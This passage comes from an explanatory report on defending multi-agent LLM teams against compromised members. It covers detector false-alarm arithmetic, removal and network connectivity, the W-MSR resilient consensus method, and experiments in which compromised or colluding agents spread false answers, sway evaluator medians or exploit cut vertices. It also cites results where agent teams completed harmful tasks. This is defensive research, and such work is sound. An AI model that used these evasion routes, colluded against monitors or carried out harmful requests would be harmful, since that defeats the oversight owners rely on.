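The same detector's accusations would be much more reliable in a team of eight with three compromised agents, about the mix in BlindGuard's tests. It would flag 2.7 compromised agents and 0.25 honest ones on average, so about 92 percent of its accusations would be right. An owner therefore can't tell from a good score in such a test how often the detector's accusations will be right in ordinary use.

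Suppose the owner acts only when a second, equally good detector flags the same agent. If the two detectors make their errors independently, both flag a compromised agent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an honest one with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance that an agent with two flags is compromised is then

0.81 / (0.81 + 99 × 0.0025) ≈ 77%.

If the two detectors' errors are independent, requiring both to flag an agent lets the compromised one escape 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. If they always make the same errors, the chance that a flagged agent is compromised stays at 15 percent. If the second detector repeats even half of the first one's false alarms, most of the benefit is lost and that chance is only about 25 percent. Language models often share mistakes, so a second model reading the same message is a poor second check. Recalculating the disputed total,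 or comparing the agent's log with the mail server's, is more likely to fail for different reasons.

Whether a 15 percent chance of compromise justifies cutting an agent off depends on what the agent can do. An owner who acts on one flag cuts off 5.5 honest agents for every compromised one. This is worthwhile only if leaving a compromised agent in place does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing an honest one. After two independent flags, the ratio falls to about 0.3. A single flag may justify suspending an agent that can make payments, but probably not one that drafts summaries.

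### What removal does to the rest of the network

If the owner removes C from the ring of five, the others form a chain:

```
  B --- A --- E --- D
```

The chain is only 1-vertex-connected, so Tomala's condition no longer holds. B's only neighbour is now A, so E and D can't settle a dispute between A and B.

A central reader that receives every test result directly is better off. It can still identify one more compromised agent in the chain, since E also tests A. But this assumes C was compromised. If C was honest and the ring contained two compromised agents, both remain and now make up half of the team, so the reader may be unable to tell them from the honest agents. A false alarm therefore removes a useful agent and reduces the honest majority that later searches need.

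Adding a link between B and D would turn the chain into a ring of four and restore 2-vertex-connectivity. The link helps only if B and D can observe each other's work.

Removal does the most damage when the suspect is a cut vertex, such as M in the two triangles. *Graph-theoretic approaches for analyzing the resilience of distributed control systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2023) uses a similar network to distinguish faults from attacks. A single random fault among n agents hits the connecting agent with probability 1/n, but an attacker who wants to split the network will always pick that agent. Automatic removal makes this easier, because the attacker can provoke a false alarm about M instead of compromising it, and the defender will then cut M off.

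### Milder responses

An owner can cut some of a suspect's links and keep others. If C can no longer send totals to D, but B and D can still test C, then C does less damage while B and D keep gathering evidence about it. G-Safeguard does something similar by blocking only outgoing messages. But blocking C's outgoing messages also stops it from reporting on B and D, so each of them loses one of the two agents that watch it.

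Agents can also keep listening to a suspect but give its messages less weight. According to the theory in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), this makes it harder for an attacker to take over a group's opinion. In the paper's experiments, the most consistent improvement came from making the honest agents more persuasive, which doesn't require identifying a suspect.

When suspicion of an agent is weak, having another agent repeat its work is a good option. In the example of 100 agents, the detector flags about six on average, so the owner could have other agents redo those six agents' tasks and compare the results. An honest agent loses nothing if its answer matches. This works for C's total, but repeating a task can't undo a leaked password or a payment.

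The owner could instead restore the suspect to an earlier state. An honest agent would lose only its recent work, and the network would be preserved. The activation repair that Xu and colleagues tested has the same advantage over isolation. But the owner has to know when the compromise began and remove whatever caused it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that undoing an attack becomes much harder once agents share memory, because the poisoned material may no longer be in the agent that introduced it. Restoring C achieves little if D has already copied C's false instruction into a file that every agent reads.

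### Agreeing without naming anyone

For some tasks the group only needs a sound result. Earlier, one agent that kept announcing the same number could pull everyone else towards it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a simple remedy called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. Every honest agent does the following in each round, where t is the fault bound:

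1. Collect the neighbours' numbers and sort them.
2. Look at the numbers above its own and discard the t largest, or all of them if there are fewer than t.
3. Look at the numbers below its own and discard the t smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than t.
4. Replace its own number with a weighted average of that number and the ones that remain.

Suppose five agents, all linked to one another, have to agree on a sales forecast. C is compromised and always announces 100. With t = 1 and equal weights, the honest agents' numbers change like this:

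| | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| After round 1 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 13.75 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| After round 3 | 13.94 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the first round, A discards 100 and has nothing below its own number to discard, so it averages 10, 12, 14 and 16. B discards 100 and 10 and averages 12, 14 and 16. With ordinary averaging, all four would have moved to 30.4 after one round and 44.3 after two, and kept approaching 100.

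The agents settle on 14, not the honest agents' average of 13. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest agents' numbers always stay between their lowest and highest starting values, however the network is connected. C could still shift the result within that range by choosing less extreme numbers.

No agent needs a map or has to work out which neighbour is lying, and *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes this as the method's main advantage. The weakness is that the agents may never agree. Suppose that everyone in the ring of five is honest, A and B hold 10, C and D hold 20, and E holds 15. With t = 1, A discards E's number, B discards C's, C discards B's, D discards E's, and E discards both A's and D's, so no agent ever changes its number.

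The agents get stuck because no member of either pair hears from enough agents outside it. LeBlanc and colleagues found the exact condition a network must meet to prevent this. In any two groups with no member in common, some agents may have at least t + 1 neighbours outside their own group. These agents must include every member of one of the groups, or there must be at least t + 1 of them across both groups. A network is (t + 1, t + 1)-robust if this holds for every two such groups. They proved that W-MSR always leads to agreement on a network with this property and can fail on any other. The proof assumes that the whole network has at most t compromised agents and that each sends the same number to all its neighbours.

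A compromised agent may instead send different numbers to different neighbours, and the limit of t may apply only to each agent's neighbourhood. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives a sufficient condition for that case: in any two separate groups, at least one agent has 2t + 1 neighbours outside its own group.

Connectivity alone doesn't guarantee either condition. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. This network is 5-vertex-connected, so Pasqualetti's method can identify two malicious agents for almost any choice of weights if every agent knows the whole network. Yet with t = 2, W-MSR can fail to reach agreement even when no agents are compromised, because each agent discards the only two numbers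 it receives from the other group. Tolerating a compromised agent can therefore require a stronger condition on the network than identifying one. An earlier version of Pirani and colleagues' survey, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), describes this stronger condition as the trade-off for an algorithm that needs little computation.

Zhang and colleagues proved that checking a network's robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a team of 15 has only about seven million pairs of groups, which a computer can check one by one. Zhang and colleagues also showed that large random networks become robust at essentially the same link density at which they become well connected, so these networks are less of a worry than the example of eight suggests.

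### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

W-MSR assumes that honest agents follow a fixed rule, but language models decide what to propose. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, and they could see everyone's proposals. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. A run succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

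With no compromised agents, 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of 16. Merely telling Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

Adding one compromised agent to eight honest ones made agreement much rarer. The honest agents seldom accepted a bad number, but they often ran out of time. An investigator can learn little from such a failure, because groups with no compromised agent also run out of time. The agents were small models from one family, and newer models may do better.

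Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether discarding extreme values helps. They used a similar game with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, all linked to one another. An ordinary program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, as many from each end as there were compromised agents. The share of runs that ended in agreement, out of ten for each setting, was:

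| Randomness setting of the model | Compromised agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Fewer than a third of the agents are compromised in all these cases, so the classical theory guarantees that some method will work, but unaided language models evidently don't find it.

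The filter can work without an exact count of compromised agents. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove six proposals from each end, every run succeeded, whether there were zero, two or four compromised agents. With no compromised agents, the unfiltered group agreed in only 60 percent of runs, so part of the filter's benefit comes from showing honest agents a narrower range of proposals rather than from stopping attackers.

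The attackers were also easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. On a second network, where not all agents were linked, the filter added little because the agents already agreed in most runs.

### Answers that have no average

Two honest versions of D's summary can't be averaged, and there is no highest or lowest one to discard. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring the answers. Worker agents each write an answer, and evaluator agents give every answer a mark from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' marks, which is the set of five marks with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' sets. It then picks the answer with the highest result.

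This method chose a correct answer on 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 and 50 for two voting methods in which a leader proposes one answer and the others accept or reject it. These estimates assume that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list, and real leaders might do better or worse.

In a test with eight honest evaluators, the system chose an honest worker's answer when six colluding evaluators were added, but chose the compromised worker's answer when seven were added, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. Colluders can all give the same marks while honest evaluators disagree, so they can shift the median in their favor even when slightly outnumbered.

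The honest evaluators also made mistakes. In one example, a wrong answer scored 83 out of 100, while two correct ones scored 80 and 56. Scoring makes free text manageable, but the result depends on the evaluators' judgement. The method is most useful when one good answer is enough and a bad one does no harm unless the team adopts it. A worker that can also send emails or make payments can still do harm even if its answer is rejected.

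### Do more links spread more harm?

Identification needs several separate routes between agents, and W-MSR needs even more links. But an attacker can use the same links to mislead more agents. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents in which one attacker argued for false answers over ten rounds, and concluded that highly connected teams were more vulnerable.

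Their results support a narrower conclusion. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in judging 153 factual statements. The centrality scores that Yu and colleagues published imply the attacker's position, and also that the outer agents of their "star" were linked in a ring. The fourth column, calculated from these layouts, is the attacker's share of the messages that an honest agent receives, averaged over all five.

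| Topology | Links | Attacker's position | Attacker's share of messages | Accuracy, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | end | 10% | 93.5% to 84.2% |
| Tree | 5 | root | 17% | 93.9% to 75.0% |
| Ring | 6 | any | 20% | 93.9% to 78.2% |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | centre | 33% | 95.0% to 66.8% |
| Everyone linked | 15 | any | 20% | 94.1% to 80.4% |

The tree has as many links as the chain but lost twice as much accuracy. The team with the most links did better than the tree, the ring and the star, and had the highest final accuracy on mathematics problems, at 85.8 percent. The attacker's share of the messages fits these results better than the number of links does, though not perfectly. Extra links between honest agents can dilute the attacker's messages. Yu and colleagues placed the attacker at the end of the chain but at the centre of the star, so their comparison can't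 separate the effect of connectivity from that of position.

The effect also depended on the content. False claims spread, but biased statements hardly did, and honest agents recognised nearly all the biased statements in every topology. When five of six fully linked agents produced harmful text, the sixth remained almost unaffected. Links also partly corrected the attacker, whose accuracy at recognising bias rose from 4.7 to 22.8 percent when all agents were linked, but never passed 10.9 percent in the tree.

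A later and much larger simulation in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the idea that sparse networks are safer. Its agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. To simulate 10,000 agents, the researchers used tables of how four language models respond to their last five meetings. After the agents had settled on one word, a fixed minority began to insist on another.

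For most of the models, a smaller minority could change the word when agents met only their network neighbours than when any agent could meet any other. In the network where the number of links per agent varied most, the median share needed to change the word was 3 percent if the minority held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if it was placed at random, and 35 percent if it held the least-connected positions.

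The two experiments measure different things, because an honest agent in NetSafe may know that a claim is false, while neither word in the simulation is more correct than the other. NetSafe also stopped after ten rounds, which may be too few to show whether a sparse network prevents an attack or only delays it. Both experiments still suggest protecting the most central agents first.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found no topology that was safest everywhere. In their tests, the attacker was a user who asked the team to do something harmful, not a compromised member. GPT-4o agents completed this share of the harmful tasks:

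| Type of task | One agent alone | Star | Chain | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Programming | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop use | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Hagag and colleagues suggest that fully linked agents did well at browsing because each could see the whole request and refuse it, while agents in the star network received only small, innocent-looking steps. When fully linked agents could also read one another's complete history, harmful completions fell from 20.6 to 15.0 percent in programming but rose from 13.6 to 18.2 percent in desktop use.

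A designer can avoid much of the conflict by using separate links for work and for checking, though none of these experiments tested this. Identification requires agents to observe one another and deliver reports, but it doesn't require them to read one another's arguments while they work. In the sales team, work could continue round the ring while a program gave each agent's output to two fresh testers, which could return only "pass" or "fail" to the owner. A compromised tester could still give a false verdict, but it couldn't use that verdict to pass instructions to another agent.
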